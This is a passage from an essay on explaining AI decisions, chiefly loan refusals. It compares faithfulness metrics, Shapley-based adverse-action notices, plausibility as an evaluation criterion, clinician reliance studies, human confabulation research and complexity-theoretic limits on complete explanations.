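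Results from real data are mixed. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of ranking words by importance on seven collections of text. Gradients beat attention weights on comprehensiveness in all seven, but attention weights beat gradients on sufficiency in five, by at most 0.015. LIME beat both methods on both measures in six, so a clearly better method may win whichever measure the tester uses. For explanations that language models write in words, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures disagreed on about 48% of cases in one set of questions.

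Researchers at the American bank Capital One found a more serious problem when they compared three measures of faithfulness on five datasets. There was little consensus among the measures' rankings of explanation methods (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*). The first measure, *prediction gap*, records how far the model's output moves when the tester disturbs the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. The second, *ablation*, disturbs the inputs in order of importance and tracks how fast the model's performance falls. The third compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shapes of the others'.

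Barr and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They took a simple model whose correct explanations they knew and shuffled a growing share of those explanations among the wrong cases. A sound measure's scores should worsen steadily as the shuffling increases, but only ablation's did. On another dataset, three different versions of an attribution method came first depending on how many top-ranked inputs the tester disturbed. With one kind of disturbance, the prediction gap even ranked random numbers above a genuine attribution. Random numbers are not a good explanation under any reasonable definition, so that result looks like a failure of measurement.

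### What a faithfulness test has to settle

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way of separating such failures from legitimate differences. They argue that every test in the family they study settles three matters: which comparisons to make, what counts as agreement between the model and the explanation, and how to combine the results. They write this as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

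where e is the explanation and ω is one comparison between the real file and an altered one. The rule ν generates the comparisons, ℓ gives each one a mark for agreement, and 𝒜 turns the marks into a single number, usually their average.

In the loan example, the comprehensiveness test compares the full file with one that lacks the missed payments, and counts a fall in the score as agreement. The sufficiency test compares the full file with one that contains only the missed payments, and counts a score that stays high as agreement. Tests that make several comparisons, removing one input, then two, then three, also have to combine the results, either by averaging them or by checking whether larger attributions go with larger drops in the score.

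They rewrote eight published tests in this form and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Some of the tests check whether the attribution predicts how much the score changes, some check whether disturbing the named inputs changes the score, and the rest check whether the named inputs can support the score on their own.

They conclude from this that researchers share one idea of faithfulness and fill in its gaps differently. Besides the eight tests, they argue that an explanation such as "missed payments" is incomplete, so one can't judge its accuracy without knowing what it claims. The bank might mean that the refusal depended on the missed payments or that they were enough to cause it. In the example, the second claim holds up fairly well and the first holds up poorly.

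The evidence from the eight tests is weaker than it looks. Shanklin and colleagues include a test only if it judges an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so it is unsurprising that the included tests share a standard. They exclude tests that retrain the model, and their scheme leaves out the view that an explanation must match the internal computation. They acknowledge that this view would be a rival idea of faithfulness, and they limit their conclusion to feature attributions and lists of important inputs.

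Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to a reasoning *process*, while Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's *behaviour*. Comparing scores cannot distinguish two models that give every possible file the same score but compute it differently. This limit has some legal importance. Behaviour is probably enough for an American notice, which lists factors but not how they counted. The CJEU's phrase about the procedure actually applied seems closer to a process, although an ordinary applicant would seldom notice the difference.

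### The case of American refusal notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to the notices in which American lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal. They chose a method that Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and for which the bank later filed a patent application. The method uses the profile of an applicant whom the model would approve as a reference. It then divides the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference score among the inputs.

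They do this much as SHAP does, but start from the reference applicant's values instead of the model's average score. The lender can group related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and name the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing reasons this way amounts to a faithfulness test, because it ranks notices by how closely drops in the score track the replacement of the named factors with the reference values. They then ask whether the setting justifies the choices built into the test.

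Nair and colleagues say their method can compare a refused applicant with any reference applicant. They note that lenders commonly use a very favourable profile, and their own example uses the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours a reference close to the approval line. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, and it is partly meant to show her where she fell short. The official commentary also lists comparison with applicants who barely passed as an acceptable method.

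This is a good argument for the choice, but the commentary equally accepts comparison with all applicants. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo method) examined an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her available credit. Delinquency was the leading reason for her low standing when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. When she was compared with passing applicants who had payment histories more like hers and used 27% of their credit on average, the leading reason was her use of credit, though neither her file nor the model had changed. A rule requiring comparison with people near the line would still have to specify which people.

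Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the model's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. A delinquency raises it by 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5. The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to the short history and 2 to the heavy use. A notice limited to two reasons would therefore name the delinquency and the inquiries.

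Yet correcting only the credit-use figure would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors would. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it. This is a weakness of the method, because notices are also meant to help people find errors. The method does have the advantage that splitting a joint effect avoids counting it twice.

Changing the rule to name whichever factor would help most if it alone were corrected would fail in a different case. Suppose the model applies a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. The missed payments in the worked example show a milder form of the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement for the Wells Fargo rule. They also leave what should count as agreement and how to combine results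 for later work, so the case study examines only the comparisons.

### Too unclear to regulate, or in need of specification

A sceptic could conclude from this that faithfulness is too unclear for the law to require. The strongest evidence for this view comes from studies in which researchers already knew the correct explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which can be read directly, to obtain perfectly faithful explanations of how images were classified. They tested existing measures of faithfulness against these explanations on datasets of 52,000 images and concluded that the measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

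But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could find that the measures had failed only because they had explanations that really were faithful. Their result is a reason to distrust the measures, but it does not show that there is no faithfulness to measure. The same is true of the shuffled explanations at Capital One.

Both studies leave a practical difficulty. For a complex model, nobody knows the correct explanation to check against, as *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) suggest judging a measure by how often it favours the more faithful of two explanations. In practice, they compare real explanations with random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than the other measures they tried. This is reassuring about detecting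 random explanations, but less help to a regulator who has to choose between two plausible ones, "missed payments" and "short employment".

Shanklin and colleagues defend an alternative reading, in which faithfulness is a sound requirement that has to be specified for each use. Barr and colleagues, despite their discouraging results, suggest something similar by comparing faithfulness with accuracy. A bank can measure a model's accuracy by how many good borrowers it refuses or by how many bad ones it accepts, and the two measures may favour different models. Lenders choose between them according to what each kind of mistake costs, without concluding that accuracy is meaningless.

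This reading fits the evidence better. The reversals in the loan example disappear once someone decides whether the notice should name what was enough for the refusal or what the refusal depended on. Some explanations are also false under any version of the test. If a bank blames an input that its model ignores, removing that input doesn't change the score. Dun & Bradstreet apparently disclosed a different score from the one that had counted against CK, and one can recognize that mismatch without choosing a precise measure of faithfulness.

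Still, an unspecified faithfulness requirement rules out little beyond such gross falsehoods. If the bank may choose the test after seeing the results, it can defend "missed payments" by its sufficiency and "short employment" by its comprehensiveness, and both defences would be correct. Someone, preferably not the bank, has to specify the test before the results are known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a more modest proposal for research papers. Every attribution depends on assumptions, so they want anyone who publishes one to state those assumptions, including the reference and what it means for an input to be absent. A regulator could ask the same of lenders, which would let an auditor repeat the calculation but would not show that the lender had chosen good assumptions.

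Whoever writes the specification also has to consider what recipients will take an explanation to mean. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the ordinary requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" for this reason. It discusses systems in which one part selects some words from a text and another makes a decision using only those words. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part demonstrably had no other input.

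However, the selecting part might make the decision itself and encode it in its selection, for example by picking words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to guess such systems' decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. This shows that the usual standard does not rule out such encoding, though it does not prove that the systems used it. A bank with a system like this could truthfully tell an applicant which lines of her file had decided her application. She would naturally assume that the content of those lines had counted against her, when it might not have.

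## Plausibility: whether the explanation convinces people

An applicant who reads the bank's explanation can judge only its plausibility, meaning whether it sounds right to her, because she cannot test its faithfulness.

Researchers measure plausibility in two ways. Some ask people how reasonable an explanation looks. Others ask experts in advance which inputs ought to matter, then calculate how closely the explanation agrees with them. A common measure of agreement is intersection over union:

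$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

M is the set of inputs the explanation names, and H is the set the experts chose. If loan officers choose income, debts and missed payments, and the explanation names debts, missed payments and postcode, two of the four inputs appear in both sets, so the score is 0.5. The score does not depend on what the model did, so an invented explanation could score as well as a true one.

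Researchers often evaluate explanation methods by their plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), which criticizes this practice, cites a review of 312 explainable AI (XAI) papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that evaluated their methods numerically, 68 measured plausibility, which made it the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

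### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank's model lowered an applicant's score because she had missed payments and because she had filled in the form in capital letters. Her debts did not affect the score, and the model has no record of her star sign. The bank could cite any of these four factors when it explains the score to her.

| | Sounds convincing | Sounds odd |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the model** | Faithful and plausible: "You missed two payments last year." | Faithful but odd: "You filled in the form in capital letters." |
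| **False of the model** | Plausible but false: "Your debts are too high." | Neither: "You are a Scorpio." |

Faithfulness and plausibility may still be correlated. A model trained on real repayments will often learn the warning signs that loan officers know, so a sensible explanation is probably somewhat more likely to be faithful than a bizarre one.

The sentence about capital letters is the most valuable of the four to anyone checking the model. Perhaps one branch typed all its forms in capitals and also made a lot of bad loans, so the model learned to associate capitals with bad loans. With this explanation, a developer knows what to repair and the applicant has a reason to contest the refusal. LIME similarly exposed the message classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". If the bank chose its explanations for their plausibility, it would tell the applicant about the missed payments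 instead, and nobody would learn of the fault.

An odd explanation may mean that the model is faulty, that it has found a real pattern people had missed, or that the explanation method has misdescribed it. The bank can check fairly easily whether the explanation is accurate by changing the capitals to lower case and running the model again. To find out whether the pattern is real, it would need to look at how other applicants repaid.

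### The case against plausibility as a test

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* examines six premises that researchers use to defend plausibility. The paper assumes that the explanations are already reasonably faithful and criticizes using plausibility to choose among them.

Plausible explanations are often easier to understand, as one premise holds, but an explanation can be clear without being plausible. The critics describe a program that distinguishes bees from flies. A heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that influenced the program, may leave viewers guessing about what it picked up on. Adding a few words that describe the highlighted features makes it clear that the program recognised the bee by a flower in the picture. The explanation is then easy to understand but implausible, because a flower is a poor basis for recognising a bee.

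Researchers also claim that plausible explanations make a system more transparent. The critics take transparency to mean showing how the model works inside, which requires a faithful explanation. A loan officer will find "your debts are too high" equally convincing whether or not the model used the applicant's debts, because the plausibility of a given explanation depends on the reader.

The premise about trust is harder to answer, because convincing explanations do seem to make people trust individual decisions. The critics' evidence comes from 35 neurosurgeons who each graded brain tumours on 25 scans. For each scan, the surgeon gave a first opinion, saw the AI's grade with a heat map, rated from 0 to 10 how well the map matched their own judgement, and then gave a final grade. Ratings averaged 6.45 in the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 in the 95 that did not. The analysis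 adjusted for how easy each scan was, but agreement could still have caused the higher ratings, since surgeons who had already reached the AI's grade might have liked the map better for that reason.

Trusting a system's individual decisions is not the same as trusting the system. If an officer discovers that the model gave a convincing explanation for a mistaken refusal, she may stop believing any of its explanations. Some users will never notice such mistakes. The critics reply that trust based on an explanation's plausibility leaves people open to manipulation, and they prove that such trust cannot make a person and a model perform better together than the better of the two does alone.

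To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose a bank officer judges 80% of applications correctly by herself and the model judges 85% correctly. If the explanations are equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong, she accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. If she accepts 70% of them and uses her own judgment for the rest, the pair's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.835. Whatever the rate, their accuracy is a weighted average of 0.85 and 0.80, so it cannot exceed 0.85, and the bank would do at least as well without the officer.

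The result changes if wrong recommendations come with less convincing explanations. Under the critics' assumptions, the pair's accuracy works out as

$$T = A\,t + H\,\big[A(1-t) + (1-A)(1-f)\big]$$

where A is the model's accuracy, H is the officer's, t is the share of right recommendations she accepts, and f is the share of wrong ones she accepts. If she accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, T is 0.905, better than either could manage alone. This assumes that she is as accurate on the cases the model gets wrong as on the rest. That is optimistic, because a difficult application is often difficult for both.

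The other three premises help to explain why plausibility seems a natural test. People judge each other's explanations against common sense, so it feels right to judge a machine's the same way. But an explanation method is an instrument for examining a model. A radiologist wouldn't reject a scanner because it showed a tumour in an unusual place, and the critics argue that human reasoning is likewise the wrong standard for what an explanation method shows.

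Another defence is that plausible explanations show that the model has learned what experts know. This can be true if a developer keeps the explanation method fixed and trains the model until its explanations resemble an expert's, since the model may improve. If a bank instead keeps its model and chooses the method with the most plausible output, the model is no better and its mistakes become more convincing. The critics compared 16 methods on brain scans and found that those with higher average plausibility gave more convincing explanations of wrong predictions. This is nearly true by definition, because the models made the same mistakes whichever method explained them, but it accurately describes the bank's situation.

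The last premise is that a plausible explanation indicates a good prediction. People generally expect this of one another's explanations, but current methods don't guarantee it. In two medical imaging tasks, the same research group found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. In another of its studies, on brain tumours, plausibility and prediction quality had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, which makes plausibility a weak guide for a doctor.

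The critics therefore advise against choosing explanation methods by their plausibility. They would still measure it to see whether a method makes wrong decisions look odd and right ones sensible. A bank could test this by having officers rate explanations of correct and mistaken refusals without telling them which were which.

### Whether an unintelligible explanation helps anyone

The case for plausibility starts with the person receiving the explanation. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, imagine a system that recommends a change in a patient's medication and explains the recommendation with SHAP values: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. Even if these numbers are accurate, they don't tell a nurse why the new dose makes clinical sense. After interviewing six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts,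 they propose systems that use language models to answer "Why does this make sense?" for people who have to act on a recommendation. Where appropriate, these systems would prioritize explanations that are plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm.

They are right that an explanation nobody can follow is useless to its recipients, and the CJEU ruled out bare formulas for a similar reason. But this is a reason to require intelligible explanations, not plausible ones. The explanation "You filled in the form in capital letters" is intelligible to anyone, even though it sounds absurd. A provider can also make SHAP values intelligible by adding what each factor means for the patient while reporting the same factors.

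Their question of why a refusal makes sense is also risky to put to a machine, because it assumes that the refusal does make sense. A language model can write a sensible explanation for a mistaken refusal as easily as for a sound one. Meske and colleagues recognise that such explanations must remain faithful, and they present their approach as a complement to methods such as SHAP.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

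Odd explanations can protect people only if someone notices them and acts. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested this, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases came with advice from an ordinary AI model, and others with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

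Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians mostly failed to benefit from the biased models' heat maps, even though the maps were faithful and some highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia.

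Part of the reason may be that they did not know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them were unaware that a model could be systematically biased. It also reports that the researchers thought written descriptions might work better than images; a coloured patch on an X-ray is harder to interpret than a sentence about capital letters.

More recent experiments have tested explanations in words, with mixed results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made the same mistake more often than people who saw none. This was true whether the suggestion came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. The explanations therefore did not eliminate the harm of bad advice, though this comparison cannot show whether they added to it. Tutors resisted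 wrong labels better than the online participants, but the groups did not differ significantly when the suggestion came with written reasoning alone.

A fact-checking experiment separates the explanation from the advice more clearly. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict and its degree of certainty, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group got no explanation beyond a restatement of the verdict, another got reasons for the verdict, and a third got reasons for the system's uncertainty.

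Half of the verdicts were wrong. People used the wrong ones 36% of the time with no explanation, 39% with reasons for the verdict and 32% with reasons for the uncertainty, but these differences were not statistically significant. Explanations did apparently replace some of people's checking. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% and 55% in the two groups with explanations. This did no measurable harm in the study, where participants could open the evidence with a click and some used it to spot errors in the AI's reasoning, but an applicant who has only a letter from the bank can't check the decision this way.

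The most favourable recent result comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group got no advice. The others got advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis.

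Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, practically the same as the 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. With the list of five, they followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. The model made only four to seven mistakes in each format, so these rates are based on few cases.

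Much of the gain over the plain diagnosis probably had other sources. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not, and radiologists who saw its reasoning were also more willing to accept correct advice. One analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but another, limited to cases in which the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant benefit.

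*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is much more pessimistic, citing research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without assessing its content. In one neuroradiology study, detailed and fluent reasons from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. This does not always happen, since neither Warren and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues found that reasons generally increased reliance on wrong answers.

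Some of the difference may depend on whether people can check the advice. Earlier research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests that explanations stop people from accepting bad advice only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A loan officer with the file open can confirm two missed payments in seconds, and the applicant can confirm them too, but the file doesn't show either of them whether the model counted those payments. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people check, for example by asking them why the AI's recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it.

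### How people explain their own choices

Long before today's AI systems were built, psychologists studied the convincing but false explanations people give of their own behavior. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

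Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by judging which causes would plausibly have led to them, rather than by remembering how they decided. On this theory, people will be right whenever the true cause is plausible, and someone who was not there should be able to guess their reasons equally well.

Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions in an experiment. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job, and the researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

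| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the facts' real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers explained their ratings of intelligence very accurately, probably because everyone knows that academic results bear on intelligence. Their explanations of the other ratings were close to worthless. In both cases they gave much the same reasons as people who had never seen the file, so a reason's plausibility to outsiders was no evidence that it was true.

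These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision but not part of the process of deciding, so failing to notice it does not show that people are poor observers of their own thinking. Even if this is right, it is little help to a refused applicant, who wants to know what caused the decision.

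In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even counting those who mentioned it afterwards, they detected no more than 26% of the switches.

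Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the face they were given in the swap had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Others described the face they had chosen, so the original reasons had not always disappeared. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. On average, explanations of swapped choices scored no differently from the rest, so a listener could not have told them apart by how confident or specific they sounded.

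Recipients can also misjudge how much they have understood. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the items had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works.

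A borrower who reads that £45,000 would have been enough might make the same mistake that people make about zips. She knows what to do next and may feel that she also knows how the bank decides. Asking her whether the letter was clear would not show whether she does, but asking her to predict the model's decision on a slightly different application might. The radiologists' opinions were also a poor guide to how much the advice helped. They rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, although those given step-by-step reasoning were 9.7 percentage points more accurate than those given the list of five.

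## Whether a complex system can be explained both briefly and completely

A scoring sheet explains a refusal both briefly and completely. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that in some settings larger models cannot be explained this well. According to its theorem, four conditions cannot all hold together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

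### Kolmogorov complexity and perplexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by no more than a fixed amount. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so it is mainly useful in proofs.

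Suzuki and Wang use a conditional version, C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the output y from the input x. If the task is to copy the input, this length is tiny, however long the input is. If x is a one-line request for a picture of a street and y is the picture, the program has to supply nearly all the detail.

Perplexity measures a model's performance as 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the right output, so lower is better. A model that gave the right next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight words. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, so the model's loss on that word is 3 bits. Over a long text, the probabilities multiply and the losses add, so a thousand such words give a total loss of 3,000 bits.

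### The inequality

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to output y on input x. Let eₓ be a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that input, |eₓ| its length in characters, and L the largest number of bits that any character takes up. Then

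$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L|e_x| + 2\log(L|e_x| + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. Averaging over the inputs and right outputs that the system meets gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X| + 2\log(L|e_X| + 1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)] + c$$

The expected loss plus the length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the expected complexity of the right output given the input, up to a constant and a small logarithmic term.

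The proof relies on data compression. Suppose you want to send the right output to a friend who already has the input. You could send her the explanation, from which her computer works out the model's probabilities, followed by a code that picks out the right output. A standard coding method gives more likely outputs shorter codes, so this code needs only about −log Q(y | x) bits. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that produces y from x, and by definition no such program can be shorter than C(y | x). So if the explanation is short and the model gives the right output a high probability, the output cannot be very complex. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

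On an ordinary binary computer, every term in the inequality is in bits. Suppose the right output has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and the model's loss is 200,000 bits. A complete explanation then needs about 800,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes. The logarithmic term reduces this by only about 39 bits. (The example assumes that the constant is small.)

It is less obvious whether 100 kilobytes is too long to interpret. Suzuki and Wang use figures of 7 bits per plain English character, 4.6 characters per word and 238 words read per minute. At those rates, 100 kilobytes (800,000 bits) is about 25,000 words, which would take less than two hours to read. But the text would have to be so compressed that it looked like gibberish, and the same content in ordinary prose would be much longer.

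Real models are much bigger than this. A model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with 7 billion weights, very small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even when each weight is cut to 4 bits. Reading it day and night would take about seven years. A shorter complete explanation may exist, but the inequality limits how much shorter it can be.

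### When the limit matters

The theorem uses brevity as a stand-in for interpretability. Suzuki and Wang assume only that people cannot understand an explanation that is too long, so ruling out short explanations rules out interpretable ones. A long text can be easy to follow if it is regular, like the million repetitions of "01", but they argue that such a text always has a short equivalent, which the theorem also rules out. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how long is too long, since a team of auditors could work through a document that would be useless to an applicant.

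A completely faithful explanation must yield every probability exactly, but it need not give any reasons. If the bank's model gives an applicant a 0.60 probability of repaying, the sentence "our model gives you a 0.60 probability of repaying" is a short and completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on her application, but it doesn't tell her why the model gave that figure. The theorem also permits short, true statements about one property of the model, such as "on £45,000 we would have lent". Suzuki and Wang recommend partial explanations like this, which cover only what matters for the application.

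The inequality is too weak to matter for a decision to lend or refuse. The complexity of an output can hardly exceed its length, because a program can always print it. A yes-or-no answer is one bit long, and the unknown constant is likely to be far larger than that. The right output in the example has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits, so it must be at least about 125 kilobytes long, about the size of a medium-sized photograph.

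The inequality is also uninformative if outputs are complex only because they are random. Suppose the right output is a record of coin tosses. Even a perfect model can give each result a probability of only one half, so its loss is about as large as the complexity of the record, and the inequality holds even with no explanation. The inequality limits explanations only when the right output is complex but a good model can still predict it. Suzuki and Wang construct an extreme case where the only right answer is one particular patternless string. A model that reliably gives this answer must store the string, and a complete explanation must contain it too.

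Nobody knows how far language or images resemble that case. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that both largely do. Their reason is that computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived.

The constant depends partly on the program that interprets the explanation. If that program contained a great deal of knowledge, the explanation could be much shorter, just as explaining a diagnosis to a doctor takes fewer words than explaining it to a patient. If the program contained the whole model, the explanation could be just the model's name, but the constant would be enormous.

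Suzuki and Wang conclude that those who govern AI should assume that explanations are always incomplete. This advice is sensible for systems that write text or draw pictures, but too broad for AI in general. A scoring sheet is a counterexample, and their inequality sets almost no limit when the output is a yes-or-no decision.

### A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

A different theorem does apply to lending, and it proves Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a simplified explanation cannot match the model everywhere. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f, which turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates it. If the shortest program for g is shorter than the shortest program for f by more than a fixed amount, f and g must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, any program for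 g would also be a program for f, so f's shortest program could not be longer than g's.

The theorem needs no assumptions about the environment or the model's performance. Suppose a bank summarises a model made of 10,000 decision trees in ten rules. Unless the trees were needlessly complicated, the rules must differ from the model's decision for some possible applicant. But the theorem does not show how many such applicants are possible, or whether any of them exist.

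*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay from the newsletter *Burden of Proof*, illustrates this with a model that classifies retinal scans. The explanation and the model might differ only on combinations of measurements that no real patient could have. The essay adds that this is reassuring only while the inputs stay the same. A new group of patients, a new scanner or someone deliberately feeding in odd cases could produce inputs for which the explanation is wrong. A recession might have the same effect on a bank's model.

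Rao also tries to show that the error can be large. Rao states that if coin tosses decide a system's answer to every possible input, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This cannot be correct as stated, because an explanation that lists three quarters of the answers, with guesses for the rest, will be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. Rao's proof method does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table's length, which is enough to show that a patternless system has no good short explanation. But this result does not cover a model that predicts repayment, because such a model must have found some pattern.

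Explanations may also have to grow quickly with the number of inputs. One way to describe a smoothly varying score is to divide each input's range into steps and record the score for every combination. With 21 inputs and ten steps each, the table has 10²¹ entries. This is a worst case, since a weighted sum of 21 inputs also varies smoothly and can be described with only 21 weights and a starting value.

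Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. *The Explainability Trilemma* contends that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, along with British defence guidance and international guidance on medical devices, overlooks this conflict. That seems unfair to Article 13, which requires only that a system be "sufficiently transparent". In CK's case, the CJEU likewise did not ask for a description of every step. A bank can truthfully state the main reasons for one refusal without a summary that predicts all its other decisions. The House of Lords committee's demand for a "full and satisfactory explanation" would conflict with the theorem only if "full" meant complete.

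The essay's practical advice is more useful. The essay recommends that anyone who relies on an explanation as evidence state which of the three aims they have compromised and by how much, on which inputs they expect the explanation to hold, and how they will notice if those inputs change. These statements would give a regulator something definite to check, alongside the measures of partial faithfulness described earlier.

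### Attributions and the effect of a change

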